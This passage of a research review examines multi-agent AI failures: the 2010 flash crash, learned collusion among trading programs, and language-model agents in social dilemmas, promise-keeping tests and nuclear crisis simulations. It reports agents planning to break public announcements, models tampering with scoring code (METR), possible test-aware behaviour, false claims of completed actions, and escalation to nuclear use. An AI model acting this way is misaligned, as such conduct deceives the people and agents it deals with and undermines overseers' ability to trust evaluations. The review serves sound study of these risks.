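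Kirilenko and colleagues classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which buy and sell constantly but hold little. These accounts made up 29 percent of the day's trading, well over a million contracts, yet together they never held more than about 4,000. Slower market makers never held more than about 1,500. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, far more than the fast traders and market makers together would hold. Other traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, bought most of the difference. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

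Because the fund's program followed trading volume, rapid trading among intermediaries could speed it up. Kyle (2014) described this effect in a set of slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, where he called the contracts that fast traders passed around "hot potato" volume. A simple calculation shows how the effect works. Suppose other investors trade *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to *m* further trades among intermediaries. If volume settles at a steady level *V*, then

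*V* = *B* + 0.09(1 + *m*)*V*.

The program sells about 10 percent of *B* each minute when *m* = 0 and about 20 percent when *m* = 5. If *m* is above roughly 10, the selling never settles at a steady level and keeps accelerating until something else stops it. The program would respond to this extra trading as if the market could absorb more sales, even though the intermediaries were holding hardly any more contracts than before.

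### Disputes about the cause

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected to the regulators blaming the fund's order. It pointed out that the order made up only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of volume while it was running, and that market sentiment was already negative. But volume is a poor measure of what a market can absorb if the same contracts keep changing hands. A more informative comparison is between the 35,000 contracts sold by 2:45 and the 6,000 or fewer that the intermediaries were ever willing to hold. CME Group also had a commercial interest in defending trading on its own exchange.

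Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in the relationship between the fast traders' holdings and prices while the market was falling, whereas the market makers' behaviour did change. This suggests that the fast programs did not malfunction or panic. They could still have contributed to the crash, because a trading pattern that is harmless on a normal day can be harmful when there are few buyers. In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others.

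Other researchers have emphasised different factors. According to a summary by Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and a large S&P 500 fund may have broken down, while Easley and co-authors found signs of abnormal order flow hours before the crash. In 2016, a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to "spoofing" the E-mini market, which means misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. How much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

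Spoofing is strategic because it depends on predicting how others will react to a false signal. The feedback the regulators described does not require such predictions. The fund's program made no demands or threats and did not model any opponent. It resembled a commitment in one respect, since it would keep selling however far the price fell. But its owner was not using this to win concessions, and the other traders did not know the rule.

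The crash had two main causes. First, the selling program ignored the price. A more capable agent would probably notice that it was driving down the price of what it was selling, and slow down. Second, the market linked fast programs to one another and to other markets while relying on intermediaries that could bear little risk. More intelligent programs would not remove that limit. A firm that can afford to hold 4,000 contracts has good reason to stop buying when 34,000 are on offer, and prices may then have to fall a long way to attract another buyer. By the transfer test, then, the crash is a good precedent for future accidents among fast, tightly connected systems, but it offers little evidence about whether two systems that understand each other will fail to agree on how to divide something they both want.

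### Traders that learn to hold back

The simulations bear more directly on strategic behaviour. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether Q-learning programs would learn to collude when trading on private information. In their market, two or more speculators learn something about an asset's value before they trade. Noise traders place orders unrelated to that value, while another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is below the asset's usual value. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, and sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against the risk of mispricing the asset. A new asset replaces the old one each period.

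The speculators would each earn more if they all traded less on what they know, because heavy buying raises the price they pay. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than usual, and each lot they buy raises its price by a fixed $1 (in the model, the market maker adjusts this amount). If two speculators compete, each buys 4 lots, the price rises by $8, and each earns 4 × $4 = $16. If they each buy 3, the price rises by only $6 and each earns $18. But if one keeps to 3 lots, the other can buy 4.5 and earn $20.25, so each is tempted to buy more, just as a seller is tempted to undercut a high price.

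Unlike petrol stations, the speculators cannot see what their rivals have done. They see only the market price, which also reflects noise trading. They can still sustain collusion with a price trigger, where everyone trades cautiously until the price moves too far, then aggressively for a while as punishment. In the example, the price moves by $7.50 if someone cheats and by $6 if no one does. If noise usually moves the price by 20 cents, the cheating is obvious, but if noise often moves it by $5, the speculators can tell almost nothing about cheating from the price.

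Dou and colleagues show that a price trigger can sustain collusion among fully rational speculators only if noise trading is low and many investors ignore news. Without many such investors, the market maker keeps prices closer to its best estimate of value. The speculators then have to trade cautiously anyway to avoid revealing what they know, so prices are too uninformative for them to detect cheating.

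In simulations that met both conditions, the Q-learning programs learned something very similar. The information each program used to choose its trades included the previous price and the values of the previous and current assets. Early in training, aggressive trading looked best because rivals often acted at random. As random experiments became rarer, the programs all traded aggressively and their profits fell. Occasional experiments then taught them that caution was more profitable after a period in which the price had moved only moderately in response to the asset's value. Caution kept price moves moderate, which led to more caution. After a large price move, the programs went back to aggressive trading, which served as punishment even though no program had a model of its rivals or a plan to punish them.

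### Collusion by shared mistake

The programs also earned more than competitive profits in markets where a price trigger could not work. Dou and colleagues call this route "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the first. Aggressive trades have more variable payoffs, because a large position gains or loses more when noise traders move the price. If an aggressive strategy has a run of bad luck, the program stops using it and so rarely corrects its low estimate of the strategy's payoff. A program keeps using a strategy that has good luck, so the overestimate eventually averages out. Over time, the programs abandon aggressive strategies even when those would be more profitable, and they all benefit when they all make this mistake.

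The size of the error depends on how quickly the programs discount old payoffs. With learning rate *α*, a payoff from *h* updates ago has weight *α*(1 − *α*)*ʰ* in the current estimate. If payoffs are independent and equally variable, the estimate's standard deviation is √(*α*/(2 − *α*)) times that of a single payoff, or about 23 percent of it at *α* = 0.1 and 7 percent at *α* = 0.01. A program with a lower learning rate is therefore less likely to drop a good strategy after a run of unlucky payoffs, but it takes longer to train.

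In a version of the paper from March 2025, Dou and colleagues report several differences that help tell the two routes apart:

| | Collusion by price trigger | Collusion by learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of less noise trading | More collusion | Less collusion |
| Effect of giving future profits more weight | More collusion | Little change |
| Main source of the extra profit | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |

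In both cases, the speculators gained at other investors' expense, the market became less liquid, and prices were less informative and further from the assets' true values. The direction of these effects matters more than their size, because Dou and colleagues describe the work as a qualitative proof of concept using simple programs that all have the same algorithm and settings.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement when the paper denies any agreement or intent. His complaint about the word is reasonable, especially if the question is whether anyone broke the law, but it does not affect the finding that other investors lose. The objection is stronger against treating the second route as a precedent for strategic AI, because those programs neither reward cooperation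 nor deter cheating.

As with pricing software, the collusion that rests on incentives should persist as agents become more capable, while the learning bias should shrink. Better agents might even sustain price-trigger collusion in noisier markets, if they could infer their rivals' trades from evidence other than the price.

When Dou and colleagues let the trading programs choose how sophisticated their own learning would be, the programs often settled on less advanced algorithms, even though any one of them could have gained by upgrading alone. If one program upgrades, the others have a reason to follow, and the extra profits disappear. So incentives may preserve a mistake that a more capable agent could correct. But this arrangement looks fragile outside the simulation. A new firm could enter with better software, and general progress in AI would give traders more capable systems even if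 they didn't seek them.

### Would circuit breakers still work?

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far or too fast. The one that stopped the E-mini was designed to prevent a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to trade automatically once the price reaches a set level. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that it was triggered when such a cascade would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, about half a percent. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. An auction then set the price at which trading restarted.

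CME Group credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing buy orders. That is plausible and fits the timing, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the pause. The price might already have been low enough to attract buyers. Individual shares also kept falling, which shows that stopping one market has limited effect when selling has already spread to others.

Agents that expect a halt may change their behaviour before it happens. If the price is down 4 points and trading will stop at 6, a trader who urgently needs to sell has a reason to sell now. If many traders reason this way, their selling triggers the halt. A five-second pause gives them little reason to hurry, but an hour-long pause would give them much more. During a halt, they could also sell related shares or funds that are still trading, so exchanges might need to coordinate their halts. But buyers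 who expect a halt could keep money ready for the reopening auction. Experimenters could test which effect is stronger by adding halts to simulated markets and telling only some of the agents about the rule. This kind of breaker would do little about collusion, because collusion in the simulations mostly keeps price movements moderate.

A pause helps in bargaining if the parties might otherwise react before they have time to communicate or check a signal. It does not help once two successors have each bound themselves to demand 60 percent, because both will still demand it when the pause ends. If both sides know a pause is coming, each may hurry to commit before it starts. CME Group could enforce its pause because every E-mini trade went through its system, but AI systems acting for rival states might have no such intermediary.

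A breaker that limited the damage from conflict would also change what the parties would accept. In Clifton's territorial example, a flexible opponent facing a demand for 60 percent accepts the remaining 40, because it expects only 35 from fighting. If a breaker halved each side's loss from war from 15 to 7.5, each would expect 42.5 from fighting and would reject 40. War would do less harm, and committing to 60 percent would no longer win concessions from a flexible opponent. But the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war would shrink from 30 to 15, so each side would have less room to misjudge what the other will accept.

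## How do language-model agents behave in shared dilemmas, and does it change with capability?

Researchers have tested language models from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in social dilemmas, and the results so far are mixed on whether better models cooperate more. A steady trend would be the best available evidence for extrapolating to advanced systems. It would be more informative than any single failure, though the models tested mostly lack the three abilities on Clifton's list.

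### Fishing in a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a natural resource for up to 12 months. In one version, they fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, all five privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it freely. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

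Each of the five agents can safely take 10 tons a month, because the 50 tons left in the lake grow back to 100. That gives each agent 120 tons over the year. If they each take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they get nothing more. But a single agent can still gain by overfishing. If one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10, the remaining 40 tons grow to only 80, so the group has to limit its next catch to 30 to restore the lake. If they share that catch equally, each gets 6 tons instead of 10. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 6 tons more than it would have by taking 10 each month, and the other four each get 4 tons less.

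GovSim also has pasture and polluted-river versions, which follow the same mathematics. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times on each of the three versions, for 15 runs per model. Eight of the 13 models in their main comparison never sustained the resource for a full year, and they usually exhausted it within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of its 15 runs (a 53 percent survival rate). Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 7 runs, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Chance could easily explain the order of the top three, but not their lead over the weakest models.

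The weaker models seem to have failed largely because they could not work out the consequences of their catches. In separate tests, a model's accuracy at calculating a sustainable catch, given its own estimate of what the others would do, accounted for 82 percent of the variation in average survival time. That correlation is not conclusive, since models that are good at one kind of reasoning tend to be good at others. Better evidence comes from an intervention in which the experimenters added a sentence to each agent's memory saying how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. Average survival rose by four months. The experimenters describe the sentence as a moral prompt, because it makes the agent consider what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also gave the agents the answer to the arithmetic, so it is unclear which part helped.

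Conversation helped too. Without it, the four best models overused the resource by 22 percent. Most discussions settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one, and an equal split is the obvious way for five identical agents to share it. The game therefore involves little of the disagreement over shares that makes bargaining hard. Piatti and colleagues came closer to this when they gave four GPT-4o agents three months to establish a norm, then added a fifth told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average catch per agent over the whole run fell from 66 to 35 tons. In one run, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

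Researchers still use GovSim, but not always on the strongest models. In August 2026, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* used it to study teams of GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-32B and similar models, which were by then more than a year old.

### Reasoning models and public goods

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, often cooperated less than other models. If agents overfish the lake because they reason poorly, these models should have cooperated more. The experiment used a public goods game, however, in which agents pay into a common fund instead of drawing on a common stock.

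Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds without talking to each other. In each round, every agent chooses whether to join a group whose members can reward or punish one another. Each agent also receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The experimenters multiply the contributions by 1.6 and divide the result equally. If all seven agents are in the same group, each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 (1.6/7) to the agent that contributed it. Each agent ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. Rewards and punishments come from a separate allowance of 20 tokens. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment takes away three.

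Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the human average of 18.3 in an earlier experiment with a similar design. The other three conventional models averaged between 13.7 and 14.9. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4, and 69 percent of its contributions were five tokens or fewer. One of its explanations included the correct observation that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff in a group without punishment.

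This is weak evidence that reasoning itself reduces cooperation. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and two of the five settings had only one run. Another model, o3-mini, contributed more when it reasoned more, with contributions rising from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

The high-effort result, though from a single run, also shows why contributions can be a misleading measure of success. Agents that contributed 12.6 tokens should have ended each round with about 47.5, counting the separate allowance, but they ended with about 37. That is less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so the loss presumably came from punishment.

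### Dilemmas with a moral side

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested nine models in MoralSim, a framework that puts two-player dilemmas into business stories. In one story, two companies develop rival language models, and each can train on data that violates users' privacy. If both respect privacy, each gets 50 of every 100 new users. If only one does, it gets 25 and its rival gets 75. If both violate privacy, the scandal reduces the total to 60, or 30 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which greed is a much stronger reason to defect than fear, because violating privacy gains a company 25 users if its rival respects privacy (75 − 50) but only 5 if its rival violates it (30 − 25).

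Backmann and colleagues used three such stories and a neutral version, each as a Prisoner's Dilemma and as a public goods game. The opponent was a program that either always cooperated or always defected. They ran each of the 32 setups five times, and in half of them, an agent that earned too little was eliminated. Across the moral stories, cooperation ranged from 7.9 percent for Qwen3-235B to 76.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini. In the neutral version, it ranged from 0 to 34 percent.

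Neither size nor reasoning explains how the models rank on cooperation. The two least cooperative, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, but so is o3-mini, which cooperated 47 percent of the time, about twice as often as the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o-mini cooperated more than the larger GPT-4o. Low cooperation is also hard to interpret as a strategic failure, because opponents that never change their behaviour give an agent no selfish reason to cooperate.

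### Twenty-five models compared

Affonso made the broadest comparison in April 2026, using 38 games. Ten of them measure cooperation, including versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, public goods games and a shared-resource game. Average cooperation in these ten games ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. That gap is 1.77 on Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, on which anything above 0.8 counts as large. For comparison, people cooperate about 37 percent of the time in single-round Prisoner's Dilemma experiments.

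The models were much more alike in competitive games and in games where players want to coordinate. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for a measure of how well the models reason about other players' reasoning. So models from different developers have become similarly competent at strategy but still differ greatly in how much they cooperate.

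The cooperation rates of three developers' models, from older to newer, show how little the changes have in common:

| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50%, GPT-4.1 Mini 39%, GPT-5 Mini 6% | GPT-4.1 54%, GPT-5.3 23%, GPT-5.4 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8%, 2.5 Flash 29%, 3 Flash 57% | Gemini 3 Pro 56%, 3.1 Pro 36% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 40% | Claude Opus 4.5 70%, Opus 4.6 72% |

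OpenAI's small models became far less cooperative over the same generations in which Google's became far more cooperative. Both lines were becoming more capable, so capability alone cannot explain the direction of the change. Affonso describes OpenAI's decline as a fall from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, but that compares a Mini model with the even smaller GPT-5 Nano. Comparing only Mini models still shows a large fall. Cooperation in the larger OpenAI models dropped and then mostly recovered, and Google's rise did not continue in its latest Pro model.

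The same data include a cleaner test of reasoning, because two of the models played both with and without extended thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without it and 39.3 percent with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without it and 26.5 percent with it. These small differences suggest that thinking at length does not make models selfish. The low contributions of o1-mini probably have more to do with how OpenAI trained it than with its reasoning.

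Anthropic's results look like the best evidence that cooperation rises with capability, though differences in opponents may explain part of the roughly 30-percentage-point gap between its larger models and Haiku. The larger models played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, while Haiku also played against other language models. As a result, Haiku's opponents had cooperated in about half of the previous rounds, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.6's opponents. Both models usually cooperate after their opponent cooperates and rarely after it defects. If Haiku's responses stayed the same but its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, the gap between the two models would shrink from about 32 points to about 17. This calculation is rough because tit-for-tat opponents cooperate more when the model does, so Opus's own cooperation partly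 explains why its opponents cooperated more.

The exact rates are also uncertain for other reasons. The larger models played each combination of game and opponent only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate comes from 56 trials, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 26 to 46 percent. Affonso's trial counts for the two parts of the study add up to more than the stated total of 51,906. But these problems are unlikely to account for swings of more than 40 points among the small models, most of which played hundreds of cooperation trials each.

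Average cooperation rates can also hide different reasons for cooperating. In games that the players knew would last ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 had almost the same overall rate, but in the last round Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 59 percent.

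Gemini's pattern fits the theory of repeated games, in which cooperation is worthwhile only if it affects what happens later. The Claude models may have a trained disposition to cooperate, or their choices may not take the end of the game into account. Affonso's data cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

### Textbook games and changes of wording

Language models are trained on a great deal of game theory, so an experiment may test their recall of a game instead of how they would act in an unfamiliar situation. Affonso tried to prevent this by labelling the options with arbitrary letters such as J and F. But GPT-5 Nano, for example, still called its choice "the dominant strategy" and the opponent's moves defections, so it had evidently recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma, or at least its structure.

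Models may recognise a game from their training data, which is a particular problem for the finding that they have converged on competent play. One of the games was a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Textbooks explain that the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, so a model can play it perfectly from memory. The results on cooperation are less exposed to this problem, because textbooks that explain why defection is rational often add that people do better by cooperating. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also retold their game as a story to two models, and Llama-3.3-70B still mostly cooperated while o1-mini still mostly defected. However, a capable model could recognise the same game in a story.

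Models' cooperation seems to depend much more on the meaning of the situation than on its exact phrasing. When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased two of their setups, the cooperation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by an average of only 1.8 percentage points. But replacing the neutral version with moral stories raised GPT-4o's cooperation from 20 to 68 percent. Most models also cooperated more in a story about business partners who had signed a contract than in stories about competitors.

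Differences in the whole setup matter at least as much. Three models appear, at least by name, in all three of the later studies:

| Model | Contribution in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Neutral version in Backmann and colleagues | Moral stories in Backmann and colleagues | Cooperation in Affonso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 20% | 49% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 33% | 76% | 50% |
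| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 6% | 23% | 31% |

Llama is the most cooperative of the three models in one study and the least cooperative in another. The studies differ in the number of players, the opponents and whether agents can reward or punish each other, so their cooperation rates need not match. But if models had stable general tendencies to cooperate, their ranking should be similar in both studies. A trend measured in one set of games may therefore not appear in another.

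### Agents that may know they are in a test

In these experiments, the payoffs exist only as numbers in a prompt, and a capable model may well infer that nothing real is at stake. It might then cooperate because it expects its developer to approve, or defect because the prompt looks like an exam question whose known answer is to defect. More capable models are probably better at noticing tests, so apparent differences in cooperation between model generations could partly reflect differences in how models respond to being tested.

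Agents have shown in other settings that they pay attention to how they are scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has caught models tampering with their scoring code instead of completing the task as intended. An agent that looks for ways to raise its score in a programming test could also try to guess what the experimenters want in a public goods game. But the tampering does not show how often agents make such guesses in these games, or in which direction the guesses would change the results. To find out, experimenters could place the same dilemma inside an ordinary task, such as buying supplies for a company, and compare agents that believe the purchase is real with agents that know it is simulated.

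### Does the trend support a forecast?

The transfer test has different results for these failures. Most of the collapses in GovSim came from limits in the agents' abilities, so they should become rarer as agents get better at predicting what others will do. The success of the stronger models in 2024 already suggests this. The greedy newcomer, however, had instructions that gave it a reason to overfish, and better calculation would not remove that reason.

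Free-riding in the public goods game comes from the incentives, but more capable agents might still avoid it if they could make binding promises to contribute as long as the others do too. The agents in these experiments could not make such promises, so their free-riding is not much evidence about how agents that can make them would behave.

The differences between models in the same game have another cause, probably training. A cooperative disposition carries over to later systems only if developers keep producing it, and the record since GPT-4o Mini suggests they do not do so reliably. An agent that can modify itself or build a successor might also change the disposition, for example because a less accommodating successor would get more out of its opponents.

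So there is no general trend to extrapolate. The results show that greater capability neither guarantees cooperation nor eliminates it. They also suggest that training choices matter, although nobody varied the training while holding everything else constant. Affonso calls the developer's identity the main predictor of cooperation, but that is mostly because of Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 54 percent and Google's from 8 to 57 percent, so knowing that either company developed a new model helps little in predicting its cooperation. A reasonable forecast would have to cover most of that range until someone tests the model. Even a reliable trend in cooperation would be a poor guide to bargaining, because the cooperative models in Affonso's study did not demand less than the others.

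Commercial pressure could push the trend toward cooperation or away from it. In MoralSim, GPT-4o's payoff score (0 for the least profitable choice, 100 for the most) fell from 80 to 32 when the moral stories made it more cooperative. Such a drop is almost inevitable against opponents that never respond to what the agent does, but the same disposition could be profitable against opponents that return cooperation and punish defection. A developer that trains its agents to earn as much as possible may therefore get cooperative or uncooperative ones, depending on the opponents used in training.

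## How do language-model agents handle promises, threats and knowledge of each other?

The agents in the dilemma experiments mostly could not make binding commitments, and they knew one another only through past moves and conversation. Other experiments come closer to testing the three abilities on Clifton's list by letting language models announce what they will do, threaten an opponent or forecast its next move. In most of these, though, an agent that says it is committed can still do something else.

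### Announcements that bind nobody

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do what they announce. Groups of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, read the announcements of the agents before it, made its own public announcement, and then chose an action. Afterwards the agents saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and rated how much they trusted one another. The experimenters used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and ran each combination of models and game 20 times.

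In groups made up of a single model, how often the agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game, so a single honesty score for each model would predict little. GPT-5.2 broke 97 percent of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 15 percent in one where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude broke none in the effort game but 62 percent in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a loss. Llama's rate ranged from 10 to 99 percent across games.

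In the settings where agents broke their word most often, they had planned more than 90 percent of their broken announcements, privately deciding in advance to announce one action and take another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where it had planned only 4.5 percent of its broken announcements.

The prompts made planned deception easy, however. They instructed each agent to maximise its outcome, had it state separately what it would do and what it would say, and reminded it of its private plan just before the final choice. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the action. So the experiment is better evidence that models will mislead others when given an easy opportunity than that they will look for one.

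Some agents became more honest with experience, but this did not always help them. When one Claude agent played the restaurant game with four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced their expensive orders. Average trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but each agent still earned 2 points a round when all could have earned 3. The agents now knew what to expect from one another but still had no reason to order the cheap dish.

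### The same promise in two restaurants

In the restaurant game, five diners split the bill equally. The payoffs that Shi and colleagues report fit this rule: if *k* diners order the expensive dish, each of them earns 8 − 1.2*k* and each of the others earns 3 − 1.2*k*.

| | The other four order cheap | The other four order expensive |
|---|---|---|
| You order cheap | 3.0 | −1.8 |
| You order expensive | 6.8 | 2.0 |

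A diner earns 3.8 more by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. Suppose all five say, "I'll order the cheap dish if the rest of you promise the same," and then order privately. Everyone has promised, so the condition is met, but a diner who alone breaks the promise earns 6.8 instead of 3. If all five break it for this reason, each earns 2. Their promises are cheap talk, meaning statements that don't themselves change anyone's earnings or options.

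Now suppose each diner can instead give the waiter the same sentence in writing. If the waiter receives five slips, he brings five cheap dishes and accepts no changes. If he receives fewer, the slips are void and everyone orders freely. Each diner earns 3 if all five hand in slips and 2 otherwise, so handing in a slip can only help. The slip is a conditional commitment, because what it binds a diner to depends on what the others have committed to. Without the condition, a diner bound to the cheap dish could end up with −1.8.

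The agents that Shi and colleagues tested had no such waiter. The researchers nevertheless conclude that Llama treated announcements as binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as cheap talk. A lone Llama agent earned 0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each. The gaps lasted all ten rounds and were wider when Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else.

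The other models clearly profited at Llama's expense, but the payoffs suggest that Llama may have been confused about what announcements meant instead of trusting them too much. By the rule above, both sides' average payoffs fit if the majority always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about 31 percent of the time with GPT-5.2 and 52 percent with Claude. In all-Llama groups, Llama ordered the cheap dish almost every time, even though the other agents had announced expensive orders. An agent that took announcements as binding would be unlikely to be most generous to agents that had announced expensive orders.

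### Promises that agents cannot keep

Agents in the restaurant could have kept the promises they broke. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises of later action that an agent cannot keep because nothing in its tools or runtime can carry them out. For example, a chatbot may promise a reminder for tomorrow although it will not run again until the user writes. They gave models 293 requests to do things like set reminders, call back and remember facts, in setups with different tools.

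When four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters had no tools and no information about their runtime, they promised something impossible or claimed to have already done it in 45.9 percent of replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 4.4 percent, although it also judged its own replies.

Tang and colleagues call a promise "anchored" if the agent also calls the tool needed to keep it, such as a scheduler. Every model sometimes promised without making the call, even when it had the right tool. Telling the open-weight models how their runtime worked nearly halved their failures on impossible tasks but made no difference when a scheduler was available.

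Anchoring could also be useful between rival agents, because an outsider can check whether an agent called a tool without guessing at its intentions. But it is weaker than a binding commitment, because an agent that schedules an action may still be able to cancel it. The agents in this experiment also made their promises to users, so they had nothing to gain by breaking them.

A commitment also has to survive attempts to talk the agent out of it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, placed an assistant in a simulated workplace chat where it had promised to do something for one colleague. When that colleague cancelled the request directly, Qwen3.5-9B still went ahead in 69 percent of runs, while the larger Qwen3.8-27B never did. But when an uninvolved colleague said to drop the promise, Qwen3.8-27B obeyed in 89 percent of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 percent.

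The larger Qwen model thus mostly replaced one error with the opposite one. If it behaved the same way in a negotiation, an opponent could get it to drop its commitments just by saying that they no longer applied. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise greatly reduced this error in both larger models, which began checking with the person they had made the promise to. The policy is easy to add, but it relies on the agent following its instructions, since nothing in the setup prevented the agent from dropping the promise.

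### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulation called Project Kahn. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, declared an intention (the "signal") and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The side that escalated further generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game.

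In 95 percent of games, at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, and 76 percent of games reached strategic nuclear threats. The 95 percent figure counts every choice from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two options that are only threats, so it may somewhat overstate actual use. Gemini deliberately chose full strategic war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because a rule simulating accidents made its chosen action more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for concessions or withdrawal.

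Payne counted 285 conditional threats, 241 of them from GPT-5.2. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of these threats, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. The threats probably helped if that rate was well below 27 percent, and probably backfired if it was well above.

Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve as highly credible 51 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for Claude and 26 percent for Gemini. The closest measure of whether the models carried out their threats is how often their actions matched their signals, which was 75 percent of the time for GPT-5.2, 72 percent for Claude and 50 percent for Gemini. Claude was reliable at low levels of escalation, but when it moved into the middle of the scale, its actions were more aggressive than its signals 70 percent of the time.

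No option in the game let a leader give up a later choice, so the threats were never binding. Payne reports that Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 percent of its games. He sees this as support for the work of Thomas Schelling, the economist who analysed how people gain bargaining power by limiting their own options, but the models could only talk about limiting theirs. Payne is also inconsistent about when opponents saw signals. He describes signals in one passage as the only communication within a turn, but writes in another that opponents saw them only on the following turn. If the later timing is correct, a signal about the current turn could not have deterred anything.

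Payne also suggests that credibility can speed up conflict, because two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible and finished their game in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With only one game per pair, differences between the models explain the results at least as well as credibility does.

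### Why did the models escalate?

The scenario may have produced much of the escalation. Payne describes the contest over territory as zero-sum, meaning one side could gain only what the other lost, so the scoring left the leaders nothing to bargain over. Some prompts also strongly encouraged the use of force. In one, the leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation.

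Payne responds to a related worry, that the Cold War framing primed the models, by pointing out that they behaved very differently in the same scenarios. This difference shows that the choice of model matters, but it does not show that any of the models would have used nuclear weapons under more neutral instructions.

Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne suggests that safety training made the model restrained until it faced certain defeat. It also had a simpler strategic reason to escalate, since an opponent cannot retaliate after the last turn. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot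 fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

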